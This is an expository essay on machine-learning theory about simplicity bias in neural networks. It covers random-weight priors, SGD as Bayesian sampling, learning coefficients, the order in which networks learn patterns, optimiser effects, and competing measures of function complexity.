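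With small weights, tanh is nearly linear. With large weights, each tanh unit acts almost like a switch, and ten layers of these units amplify small differences, so similar inputs can receive unrelated outputs. Physicists call this the chaotic regime. As $\sigma_w$ rose, the tanh networks' bias towards simple functions weakened. ReLU networks hardly changed, as one would expect, because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive number mostly scales its outputs without changing their signs.

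Mingard and colleagues then chose target functions of different complexity and trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors. They used a variant of SGD that concentrates on the examples the network currently gets wrong, with 1,000 random initializations for each target. A learner that chose at random among the $2^{64}$ labellings of the other 64 inputs did no better than chance. On simple targets, networks initialized with $\sigma_w = 1$ made far fewer errors on the unseen inputs than those initialized with $\sigma_w = 8$. Both did badly on very complex targets. The function that the $\sigma_w = 1$ networks found most often was usually simpler than the target, whereas the $\sigma_w = 8$ networks usually found functions more complex than the target.

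### Why the bias has to be so strong

The $\sigma_w = 8$ networks have a simplicity bias too, as nearly any predictor does on some measure. Mingard and colleagues estimate that $P(f)$ for the simplest functions in these networks is about $10^{25}$ times the average over all functions. This bias is still too weak to offset the far greater number of complex functions. The number of strings with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, since each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions. With an ideal compressor, about half of all functions would have the maximum complexity and a quarter would be one bit below it.

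The relevant quantity for a learner is therefore $P(K)$, the total probability of all functions with complexity $K$. If $P(f)$ falls as $2^{-K}$, it exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions and $P(K)$ is flat, so a random network is about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. If $P(f)$ instead falls as $2^{-\alpha K}$ with $\alpha = 0.9$, functions of complexity 100 are together $2^7$, or 128, times as likely as functions of complexity 30. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the ratio is $2^{35}$, about 34 billion. In the experiments, $P(K)$ was nearly flat for $\sigma_w = 1$ and rose steeply with complexity for $\sigma_w = 8$.

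Mingard and colleagues also trained the learners on 100 inputs while discarding every solution above a maximum complexity. If this limit was below the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the data. The best results came when the limit equalled the target's complexity. Raising it further made the random learner steadily worse but scarcely affected the networks with $\sigma_w = 1$, because they rarely produced the more complex solutions it allowed. These networks could express every function, but their bias toward simple ones gave them the same benefit as a limit.

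$P(K)$ is known before training, so it can be used to predict how complex the learned functions will be. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs fits $m$ random training examples with a probability of about $(1-\epsilon)^m$. For 64 examples, that is 0.1% if the function is wrong on a tenth of the inputs and about 60% if it is wrong on one of the 128. The forecast multiplies $P(K)$ by this probability, averaged over the five most accurate functions found at each complexity. It matched the main pattern in the trained networks for three targets, several training-set sizes and both values of $\sigma_w$. One concern about the experiment is that larger starting weights also change how training proceeds. The forecast helps with this because it tracks the difference between the two kinds of network without using any information about training.

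The evidence for larger problems is less direct. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, test error rose with $\sigma_w$ and with depth, and networks with larger random weights computed more complex functions on MNIST images. These problems are too large for the forecast, so Mingard and colleagues rely on the resemblance to the 7-bit case. The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that specialists disagreed sharply about whether that is enough. One reviewer called the 7-bit setting "extremely unrealistic" and never changed their recommendation. Mingard and colleagues compared it to the Ising model, a drastically simplified model of a magnet that taught physicists a great deal about real magnets. They also reported similar results in the limit of infinitely wide networks and in a test with 128 input bits. Their reply is convincing on the question they set out to answer,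 which is why networks with many weights generalise at all, but it does not extend to language models. They attribute much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 to biases that the optimiser introduces, beyond simplicity bias at the start of training.

### Gradient descent or the volume of weight space

If simple functions occupy most of weight space, gradient descent may find them only because they are everywhere. The alternative is that gradient descent has a preference of its own. To separate the two, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared two probabilities for each function $f$ that fits a training set $S$. $P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid S)$ is the chance that training from a random start ends at $f$. $P_{\text{B}}(f \mid S)$ is the chance that random weights compute $f$, given that they fit $S$. The second is a Bayesian posterior, with $P(f)$ as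 the prior belief and the training labels as the evidence. For functions that fit the data it is simply

$$P_{\text{B}}(f\mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where $P(S)$ is the chance that random weights fit the training set.

To estimate the first probability, they trained between ten thousand and a million networks on the same data for each setting, stopped each one when it first reached zero training errors, and recorded the labels it gave to a set of test examples. Networks that gave the same test labels counted as computing the same function. They estimated the second probability mathematically, using the fact that the outputs of an extremely wide random network follow a joint normal distribution that can be calculated.

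The two probabilities agreed closely for several architectures, on images, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of gradient descent. Among functions with no training errors, $P_{\text{B}}$ varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude. The few functions with high values were simple, had low test error, and were the ones that training found. The paper concludes that the map from weights to functions is the main source of the bias and that gradient descent makes smaller adjustments, which depend on settings such as batch size. With one of the two loss functions, however, the comparison covers only functions that both methods found, so it would miss a function that training often reached but random sampling never did.

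If gradient descent does behave like random sampling, $P(S)$ also yields a guarantee. Valle Pérez and colleagues used an older theorem by which the expected error $\epsilon$ after $m$ training examples satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

so the more of weight space fits the training labels, the lower the error. They turned image collections into two-class problems and trained on 10,000 images. For a convolutional network the guarantee on MNIST was an error of at most 13.4%, against an actual 2.3%. On CIFAR-10 it was 48.5% against 32.0%, only just better than guessing. When they replaced some labels with random ones, $P(S)$ fell by many orders of magnitude and the guarantee worsened along with the real error. In the same paper they saw hints that gradient descent adds something, because trained weights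 varied much less than the random weights that gave the best guarantees.

A more direct test is to train networks without gradients. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang and colleagues did this by "guess and check", drawing random weights until some setting fit all the training examples. They also used a search that tries changes to the weights and keeps those that lower the loss. Both methods produced networks that did about as well on new cases as networks trained with SGD. But guess and check is only practical for tiny training sets. If a random network had an even chance of getting each label right, fitting 40 images would take about $2^{40}$ draws, or a trillion. It is unknown whether networks found without gradients would still do as well as SGD-trained ones with thousands of training examples.

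*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that guess and check can fail in a simplified problem, where the learner fills in the missing entries of a partly known table of numbers by multiplying several matrices together. Guess and check generalises worse as the matrices get wider, but gradient descent does not. Guess and check generalises better as the number of matrices grows. So the share of weight space a function occupies explains a lot in small networks, but how much it explains depends on the network's width and depth, and language models are very wide and fairly deep.

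### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a more precise account of how volume and simplicity are related. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weights near a solution whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of that solution's loss. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, as in textbook statistics, a model with $d$ weights has $\lambda = d/2$. Neural networks usually have a smaller value, because some changes of weights make no difference. Suppose that a model has two weights and that only their sum matters, so that the loss is $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$. The weights with a loss below $\epsilon$ form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2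 and not 1. When $\epsilon$ falls from 1 to 0.0001, the volume falls by a factor of 100. It would have fallen by a factor of 10,000 if both weights had mattered.

For a Bayesian learner with $n$ training examples, the cost of a region of weights in bits is approximately

$$nL + \lambda \log_2 n$$

where $L$ is the average loss per example. This has the form of a two-part code, with $\lambda \log_2 n$ in place of the length of the model, so here too the preferred solution depends on the amount of data. A loss that is lower by 0.001 bits per example makes up for a learning coefficient that is higher by 100 at ten million examples, but not at 100,000.

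The theory's simplicity term comes from the geometry of the weights, so it does not have to be added by hand. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau et al., 2023) shows how to estimate $\lambda$ for a trained network by letting the weights wander randomly around the solution and recording how much the loss rises. However, the formula describes a learner that samples weights in proportion to how well they fit. Gradient descent only approximates this, and nobody has established how closely it does so for large models. A low $\lambda$ also means only that many directions in weight space are free. Two networks that compute the same function can have different values of $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ cannot be used to determine what the weights that matter are computing.

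### Architectures with a different bias

Mingard and colleagues' tanh networks show that the bias depends on design choices. Damien Teney and colleagues studied this more systematically in *Neural Redshift* (2024). They gave untrained networks two-dimensional inputs, so that each random function could be drawn as a picture, and measured how quickly the picture varied from place to place and how well it compressed. ReLU networks gave simple pictures across a wide range of depths and weight sizes. With other activation functions, such as tanh or sine, the pictures became more complex as the weights grew. Residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the numbers passing through a layer), both standard in modern networks, also favoured simplicity. Teney and colleagues concluded that neural networks have no inherent simplicity bias, and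 that one can build an architecture biased towards almost any level of complexity.

Transformers, the architecture of language models, use these same parts, and untrained transformers showed a bias towards simple sequences. This is weak support for the simplicity premise, because an untrained transformer may favour repetitive strings over varied ones, but the premise concerns a choice between two complex solutions that both predict trillions of words well.

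In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues asked when a different bias does better. They used a program to adjust the shape of the activation function for each task, so that networks trained with it would do well on held-out data. For image classification, the program found a function almost identical to a ReLU. For tables of mixed data, regression, some small arithmetic tasks and cases in which networks tend to pick up shortcuts, it found activation functions that favoured more complex functions and gave better results. Mingard and colleagues also found, in the 7-bit experiments, that a strong simplicity bias did not help on complex targets.

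Given these findings, the simplicity bias of today's networks may partly reflect how engineers selected them. Over decades, engineers kept the architectures that worked on the problems they cared about, and many of those problems have simple solutions. The bias could therefore be weaker or less suitable for other kinds of problems. The shortcut cases matter most here, because in them people wanted the more complex function.

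### Complexity measured from outputs alone

The 7-bit experiments measure only each network's 128 output labels. $P(f)$ combines all the weight settings that give the same labels, and Lempel-Ziv complexity is computed from the string of labels. Suppose one network has a separate unit for each of the 128 inputs, and another counts the input bits that are 1 and checks whether the count exceeds three. If both return the majority value of the seven bits, they compute the same function with the same complexity. $P(f)$ does not distinguish them, although the first is a memorised table and the second has internal structure. The experiments can support the claim that training favours simple functions, but inferring internal structure requires a further claim about which of the many ways of computing a function training produces.

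On larger problems, functions are defined even more coarsely. The comparison of SGD with random sampling counted two networks as the same function if they agreed on the test images. A network that recognises cows and one that recognises grass would count as the same function if cows and grass always appeared together in those images. The measured bias towards simple functions with low test error therefore doesn't show whether training favours the cow recogniser or the grass recogniser.

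Small Boolean functions also leave little room for structure. The 128 labels come from a rule the experimenter chose, and there is nothing else behind them for the network to model. A short rule is therefore nearly the same thing as a short description of the labels. For text, a short description of the outputs can differ from a faithful model of what produced them, as in the tide log example.

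## What gradient descent learns first

Drawing weights at random leaves out training. A network computes a long series of functions during training, and researchers can test them by saving copies of the network along the way. In many experiments, the early functions are simpler than the later ones. Researchers also call this a simplicity bias, but it concerns the order of learning, whereas the simplicity premise concerns the solution a network has when training stops.

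### Two patterns in a linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the exact order of learning for a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions. Such a network multiplies its input by one weight matrix and the result by a second. The two matrices multiply into a single matrix, so the extra layer doesn't expand what the network can compute, but it does change how the network learns.

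Suppose the network has to learn facts about a swan, a wren, an oak and a daisy, with a separate input unit for each. Four of its outputs, for properties such as moving or having eyes, should be 1 for the animals and −1 for the plants. A fifth should be ½ for the swan and the oak, which are large for their kind, and −½ for the wren and the daisy. These data contain two patterns, animal against plant and large against small. The singular value decomposition separates such patterns and gives each a size, which here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first pattern has sixteen entries of 1 or −1, so its size is 4, and the second has four entries of ½ or −½, so its size is 1.

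Let $a$ be the strength with which the network currently reproduces a pattern of size $s$, so that learning is complete when $a = s$. This strength is the product of two weights, one in each layer. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight at a rate equal to the remaining error, $s-a$, times the other weight. If the two weights start out equal, it follows that

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

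with time in units that depend on the step size. The time the strength takes to grow from $a_0$ to half its final value is then

$$t = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{s-a_0}{a_0}$$

When both patterns start at strength $a_0 = 0.001$, the pattern of size 4 reaches half its final strength at $t \approx 1.04$ and the pattern of size 1 at $t \approx 3.45$. At $t \approx 1.61$, the larger pattern is at 99% of its final strength and the smaller one is at about 2%. For a while, the network distinguishes animals from plants but gives nearly the same outputs for a swan and a wren.

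A single-layer network trained on the same data follows $da/dt = s-a$, so from a start at zero every pattern reaches half its final strength at $t = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, whatever its size. The staggered learning in the two-layer network therefore comes from multiplying the layers' weights, because a tiny weight in one layer slows the growth of the weight it multiplies in the other.

Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulated networks that started from small random weights. They trained the networks on 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated along a branching tree as if the items shared common ancestors. The formula was a reasonable approximation for linear networks and for a network of tanh units, though they warned that the match for nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) reports that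 patterns of nearly equal size do not separate cleanly, and that nobody yet knows whether the sequence always appears when the patterns influence one another during training.

The network learns the largest pattern first, which need not be the simplest. Telling large from small is no more complicated than telling animals from plants, and the network would have learned it first if a hundred outputs had depended on it. The number of patterns the network has learned does rise steadily in this example, but that is only one, rather particular, measure of complexity.

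### From saddle to saddle

The loss of such a network falls in steps. While all the weights are close to zero, the gradient is also close to zero, because each layer's gradient has the other layer's weights as a factor. The loss stays flat, drops as the first pattern grows, and flattens again while the second is still tiny. During each flat stretch, the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. This is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

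*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the account to ReLU networks, convolutional networks and attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens. It starts from the fact that a large network contains the points where a smaller network's gradient is zero. Near such a point, the large network behaves like the smaller one. If a unit with zero weights is added to a small network at one of these points, and the unit outputs zero, the enlarged network computes the same function and its gradient is still zero. The same is true if one unit is split into two copies that divide its outgoing weight between them. The copies stay identical during training because units with identical weights receive identical gradients.

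On this account, a function is simple if a few units can compute it. Simplicity therefore depends on the number of patterns for linear networks, kinks for ReLU networks, and heads for attention layers.

The theory gives two reasons why units come into use one at a time. In linear networks, it happens because larger patterns in the data grow faster. In a simplified form of attention, it happens because of the random starting weights. Each head grows roughly as $dv/dt = v^2$, so a small initial lead becomes a large one. If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008, the first reaches 1 at $t = 99$, when the second is still at about 0.04. Zhang, Saxe and Latham tested the difference in simulations. Giving all the patterns equal size removed every plateau but the first from linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in attention. Adding heads also shortened the plateaus in attention,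 while widening a linear network had little effect.

The theory also predicts that the steps disappear when the starting weights are large and random. Such weights are almost never near a saddle of this kind, so the loss falls smoothly. Networks of tanh units probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general, even from small weights. The analysis of training covers only two-layer networks, although the simulations include some deeper ones. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) has since proved that when a deep ReLU network leaves its first saddle by the best route, one pattern in the weights of each deeper layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as large as any other, which guarantees only a factor of two in the sixteenth layer.

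Early stages can also make later ones possible. In *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (2023), Abbe and colleagues studied functions that depend on a few of $d$ inputs, and defined a function's "leap" as, roughly, the number of new inputs a learner must discover at once. If each input is 1 or −1, the function $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ has a leap of 1, since each term adds one input to those before it. The function $x_1x_2x_3$ has a leap of 3, because knowing only one or two of its inputs gives no information about the answer. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the number of steps SGD needs grows as $d$ to the power of the leap, or as $d^2$ if the leap is smaller than 2, and they prove a version of this for certain functions and two-layer networks. With 100 inputs, that is on the order of 10,000 steps for the first function and a million for the second. SGD learns the function with the longer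 formula much faster, so it doesn't learn functions in order of description length.

### Straight lines and slow waves

Experiments on ordinary deep networks found a similar progression by other measures. Kalimeris, Nakkiran and colleagues (2019) compared networks during training with linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and check the total against a threshold. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports their finding that a linear classifier could explain most of a highly nonlinear network's predictions in the first phase of training, and that more complex behaviour came later. Tanh networks with small weights start out nearly linear, which would explain the first phase in their case.

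Rahaman and colleagues (2019) measured a function's complexity by frequency, meaning how rapidly the function varies as its input changes. Any reasonably smooth function is a sum of waves, some slow and some fast. They found that networks often fit the slow waves first, which is called spectral bias or frequency bias. For example, suppose a network has to fit $\sin(2\pi x) + \sin(20\pi x)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, which is one slow wave with ten quick ripples on top. Early in training, the network's output would be a smooth curve through the middle of the ripples.

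Frequency bias depends on how a model is designed. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that read series such as electricity use in patches of consecutive values and forecast what comes next. They gave two versions of one model a signal made of a slow and a fast wave. The version with patches of 16 values largely missed the fast wave, while the version with patches of a single value captured it much better. In many series the slow waves carry most of the signal and the fast ones are mostly noise, so the larger patch does well on standard tests. It hurts forecasts of chaotic systems, where the fast variation determines what happens next.

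Slow waves in a function are different from low-order patterns in data, and results about one do not necessarily apply to the other. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, stresses this and suggests that networks may not prefer slow waves or low-order patterns as such. They may first learn whatever occurs disproportionately often in their data, and those patterns may be mostly slow and low-order, either because nature is that way or because of how people collect data. The linear network fits this explanation well, because it first learned the pattern that accounted for more of the data.

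### Word statistics before context

The simplicity of a statistic of text is usually measured by its order. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) showed that networks trained with SGD to classify inputs first learn differences between the class averages, then how pairs of input coordinates vary together, and only later the relations among three or more coordinates. In language the counterparts are n-grams, sequences of $n$ consecutive tokens. If each token is written as a list of zeros with a single 1 at its own place in the vocabulary, the average of these lists over a corpus gives the frequency of each token. Multiplying entry $i$ of one token's list by entry $j$ of the next token's list and averaging over the corpus gives the frequency of token $i$ followed by token $j$. Single-token frequencies are thus first-order statistics, pair frequencies are second-order, and so on. Belrose and colleagues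 (2024) used this correspondence to extend the earlier result to language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews their work.

Their evidence was a series of U-shaped loss curves. If a program generates text from pair frequencies alone, a young language model's loss on that text falls as the model picks up the frequencies of pairs. Later the loss rises again, because the model has come to expect longer patterns that the artificial text lacks. Rende and colleagues reported a matching result for transformers in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024). The models first learned interactions among few tokens and then interactions among many. ("Hot" followed by "dog" is a two-token interaction, because the pair predicts something that neither word predicts alone.)

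*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) correlated the predictions of many models with those of n-gram tables. With more training, the predictions came to resemble those of tables with longer sequences. Small models eventually matched the long tables almost as well as large models did, but they kept a stronger resemblance to the short ones. In large models the resemblance to short tables declined but did not vanish, since models still gave common words more probability than the four preceding words justified.

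Like the 7-bit experiments, these studies examine only outputs. A model that has moved past n-gram tables might have learned grammar, facts, or just more associations.

### Grammar, skills and facts

Language models seem to learn grammar early and sometimes abruptly. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found that in models trained to fill in masked words, sudden drops in the loss coincided with learning syntax. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models learn grammar and facts at different rates, and that different architectures learn points of grammar in the same order. The total loss can hide these patterns because it combines many separate improvements that happen at different times, so it usually falls smoothly.

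Liu and colleagues looked for a common order in which models learn skills. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word, turning a verb into its "-ing" form or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones. One composite task asks for the "-ing" form in capital letters, so that "run" becomes "RUNNING". They tested open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, using saved copies from about every 20 billion tokens over the first trillion tokens of training. A skill counted as emerged when accuracy first passed a fixed level, 80% in the main comparison.

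Liu and colleagues found that models learned copying first, then changes of case, changes of word form, tasks that need knowledge, such as translation, and finally a long tail of harder or composite tasks. The order was similar across models. Over 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was 0.87 between a model trained mainly on code and one trained mainly on ordinary text. Agreement dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues defined emergence as reaching a fraction of each model's own best score. They argue that a weak model with a poor best score can meet this definition without being able to do the task.

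In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than the simple tasks it combines. This is limited evidence that models build up composite skills from parts. A model that produces "RUNNING" by forming the "-ing" form and then capitalising it cannot do so reliably while it often fails at either step, so the composite has to cross the 80% threshold later or at the same time. The 22 exceptions are more informative because the models may have reached those answers by a route the task designers did not have in mind. Liu and colleagues say that their breakdown into parts describes the tasks, not necessarily the models' internal steps.

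Pan and colleagues treat a language model as the first part of a two-part code, and offer an explanation for why it should learn syntax before facts, and common facts before rare ones. For each limit on the model's length, they consider the lowest loss that any model within the limit can achieve. If the limit is tight, the best use of the space is to store whatever saves the most bits in encoding the data.

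Suppose a fact takes 100 bits to store and saves 10 bits each time it appears in the text. A fact that appears 1,000 times saves 10,000 bits, or 100 for each bit stored. One that appears five times saves 50 bits, which is less than it takes to store. A grammar rule might take 10,000 bits to store, but if it saves half a bit in each of ten million sentences, it saves five million bits, or 500 for each bit stored. The grammar rule therefore belongs in the model before either fact, even though it takes 100 times as many bits to store.

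This ordering by savings per bit agrees with the suggestion in *Position* that frequent patterns come first. Pan and colleagues tested it by training models of different sizes on facts about invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Small models learned only the most frequent facts and gave wrong answers on those below a certain frequency, however long they trained. This threshold was lower for larger models. The theory also predicts that learning grammar takes less data than learning facts. The excess loss from grammar shrinks in proportion to the amount of text, while that from facts shrinks more slowly. A hundred times more text might divide the first by 100 and the second by only 10.

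The experiment varied model size, and the theory describes an ideal learner with a fixed budget, so neither directly shows what gradient descent learns in its first thousand steps. Zucchet and colleagues (2025; also reviewed in *Understanding AI from the Inside*) found that models go through a long plateau before they acquire facts, and that its length depends on how often different people and things appear in the data. The order of learning during training seems to roughly match the order as model size increases.

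### Optimisers that change the order

All the theory so far assumes plain gradient descent or something close to it. Developers of large language models use a different optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately, has long been the default. Muon, a newer optimiser, has spread quickly because it trains models faster, and DeepSeek used it for its V4 model.

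Muon treats the update to each table of weights as a sum of patterns, like those in the linear network, and rescales them all to the same size before applying them. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version. In the example of the swan and the wren, both weights behind each pattern now grow at the same constant rate, so every pattern has strength $a = t^2$ until it reaches its final size. The two patterns are equally strong until $t = 1$, when the pattern of size 1 is complete, and the pattern of size 4 is complete at $t = 2$. The network therefore finishes learning the smaller pattern first, and there is no stage at which it has learned only the larger one. The paper also proves a similar result for simplified attention, where the heads all learn at once.

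They then looked for consequences in a task with seven input channels and seven output channels. Each input channel had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to turn each number into the same fixed output whatever the channel. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of channels. A network trained with SGD fitted those 14 perfectly and also got the other 35 right. Its middle layer had settled close to four patterns, as many as the task requires. A network trained with the simplified Muon also fitted the 14 perfectly but failed on the rest, and its middle layer used many more than four patterns.

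A small transformer gave a similar result. Its training sequences moved around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, and it was tested on steps of −2, which it had never seen. The model handled −2 nearly as well as 2 when trained with SGD, but did poorly on −2 when trained with Muon.

In a task with two clues, the better optimiser depended on the data. Dragutinović and colleagues added to each picture of a handwritten digit one bright pixel whose position gave away the answer. When they later made the pixel and the digit disagree, the network trained with SGD went mostly by the digit and the network trained with Muon mostly by the pixel. As they made the pixel brighter in training, the advantage passed to Muon. With a strong enough pixel, the easy clue became the pattern that SGD learned first. (Experiments on shortcuts that persist have their own literature.)

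All these networks were tiny, and Dragutinović and colleagues say their results leave open what Muon does at scale. They also note that nobody yet knows how to train large models with plain SGD, because it becomes unstable. The comparison that would matter most for language models, between Muon and plain SGD at scale, cannot yet be made.

In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied sharpness-aware minimisation. This method moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. It steers training away from regions where the loss changes steeply. In a simplified attention model, the method slows the learning of every feature but slows the strong ones proportionally more, so the learning times become more even. Gangavarapu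 and colleagues measure simplicity bias by how uneven these times are, so by their measure the method weakens the bias. They think this weakening is an important reason why the method generalises better.

The method is too slow for large models, with one version taking more than six times as long as a standard optimiser, so the researchers tried to imitate its effect by changing the training data. They trained a small model briefly, found the examples whose loss stayed high, and included more of these when training larger models. On mathematical problems, fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion weights improved by up to 18% in relative terms. Training on more hard mathematics could help for other reasons, so the gain does not establish that a weaker simplicity bias was the cause.

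The two groups seem to disagree about whether the bias helps generalisation because they studied different kinds of task. Passing through simple stages helped SGD when one small solution covered every case, including unseen ones. Mathematical problems require many skills, some of them rare, and a learner that spends most of its time on the strongest patterns learns the rare ones late.

### Learned first and kept at the end

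*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) distinguishes between the simplicity of random networks, the simplicity of the final function and the order in which a network learns. The simplicity premise is about the final function. Evidence that a network learned something simple first supports the premise only if the simple thing, or its simplicity, lasts until the end of training.

Given enough hidden units and enough time, the linear network learns both patterns at full strength. The order in which it learns them doesn't affect the outcome, because the training data allow only one solution. The single-layer network, which learns both patterns at the same pace, and the network trained with the simplified Muon end with exactly the same table. With a single hidden unit, the outcome would be different. Saxe and colleagues showed that a network with too few hidden units ends with the strongest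 patterns it has room for, so this one would tell animals from plants but never learn about size. Stopping the training early would have a similar effect.

The order of learning also matters when a simple function already fits all the training data. The loss is then at its minimum and the gradient is zero, so training doesn't push the network towards a more complicated solution. This is plausibly what happened in the task with seven channels, where the 14 training combinations left the other 35 undetermined and SGD had reached a perfect fit with only four patterns. The order of learning would support the simplicity premise in cases like this, where the network keeps what it learns first and that is also the structured solution.

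Language models, by contrast, never get close to zero loss on text they have not memorised, and there is always a rarer fact or a longer pattern that would lower the loss a little more. So training continues past a simple function, adding to it and sometimes replacing parts of it, as the declining resemblance of large models to short n-gram tables suggests. The two-part code also predicts that more complex features will replace simpler ones as the data grow. Marty and colleagues tested this by varying the amount of training data on a partly artificial benchmark, and found that networks moved from simple features to complex ones in the same order as an ideal two-part code.

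What a language model learns first also gives little support to the inference from compression to internal structure. Token frequencies are simple, but they contain almost no information about the world the text describes. If the inference is right, the model must acquire the structure later, but what it learns later could be general rules or more narrow heuristics, and the order of learning does not distinguish between the two. Some networks even reverse the order the premise predicts, memorising their training examples first and learning the general rule only long after the training loss is close to zero.

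## Different measures of simplicity and whether they agree

The experiments described so far use "simple" in several senses. In the work on random networks, a function was simple if the list of its outputs compressed well. In the work on training, it was simple if it combined few patterns, varied slowly or depended on few tokens at a time. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) collects further definitions and notes that researchers don't agree on what the word means. Paren expects the measures to agree in practice, except for carefully constructed functions, because each measure reflects how much information it takes to describe a function. The exceptions matter here because the simplicity premise depends on the functions that are simple for a network being the structured ones.

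### What each measure counts

Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output, regardless of how long the program runs. A short program can print the billionth digit of π, but only after a lot of computation, whereas a network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "speed prior" adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so doubling the running time adds one bit. Lempel-Ziv complexity uses one particular compressor instead of the shortest program, and applies it to the outputs in a fixed order.

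The number of linear pieces is a geometric measure of simplicity. Paren reports that Shah and colleagues (2020) count the flat pieces in the boundary between inputs that get different answers, and use the smallest number needed to classify the data as well as possible.

Networks that compute the same function can differ in weight norm, the sum of the squared weights. If a ReLU unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, the sum is 2. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises the sum to 100.01. To compare functions by weight norm, one has to take the smallest sum with which a given architecture can compute each function with a fixed margin.

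Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, define the influence of a yes/no input as, in effect, the probability that flipping it changes the answer. Total sensitivity is the sum of the influences of all the inputs. Noise stability instead measures how closely the new answer tracks the old one when all the inputs are randomly disturbed at once.

For yes/no inputs, frequency and sensitivity are closely related. If inputs and outputs are 1 or −1, every function is a weighted sum of products of inputs, such as $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 0.5x_1x_2x_3$ for the majority of three bits. A product of many inputs is like a high-frequency wave, because flipping any one of them reverses its sign. The total sensitivity is the average number of inputs in a product, weighted by the squared coefficients, which add up to 1. For the majority of three bits, it is $3 \times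 0.25 + 3 \times 0.25 = 1.5$.

### Three functions of 21 bits

Total sensitivity differs widely among three functions of 21 input bits: copying the first bit, taking the majority value, and computing the parity, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd. Flipping the first bit always changes the copy and flipping any other bit never does, so the copy's total sensitivity is 1. Flipping any bit always changes the parity, so its total sensitivity is 21, the highest possible. Flipping a bit changes the majority only when the other 20 bits split evenly, which happens in 184,756 of their 1,048,576 settings, or 17.6% of the time. The majority's total sensitivity is therefore 21 times 0.176, or about 3.7.

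| Measure | Copy one bit | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest program | very short | very short | very short |
| Lempel-Ziv words in the list of 2,097,152 outputs (about 100,000 for coin flips) | a handful | at most a few hundred | a few dozen |
| Flat pieces in a boundary that works | 1 | 1 | 21 parallel planes |
| Smallest sum of squared weights for one unit with a margin of 1 | 1 | 21 | impossible |
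| Total sensitivity | 1 | 3.7 | 21 |
| Chance that the answer survives if each bit flips with probability 5% | 95% | 88% | 55% |

Copying is simple by every measure. A single plane can separate the answers for both copying and majority, but majority needs 21 times the squared weight because its answer depends on all 21 bits. Parity is close to the worst possible function by sensitivity and noise stability. Its answer stays the same under noise only 55% of the time, which is little better than chance. But parity can be written as a one-line program, and its outputs compress about as well as those of very regular functions.

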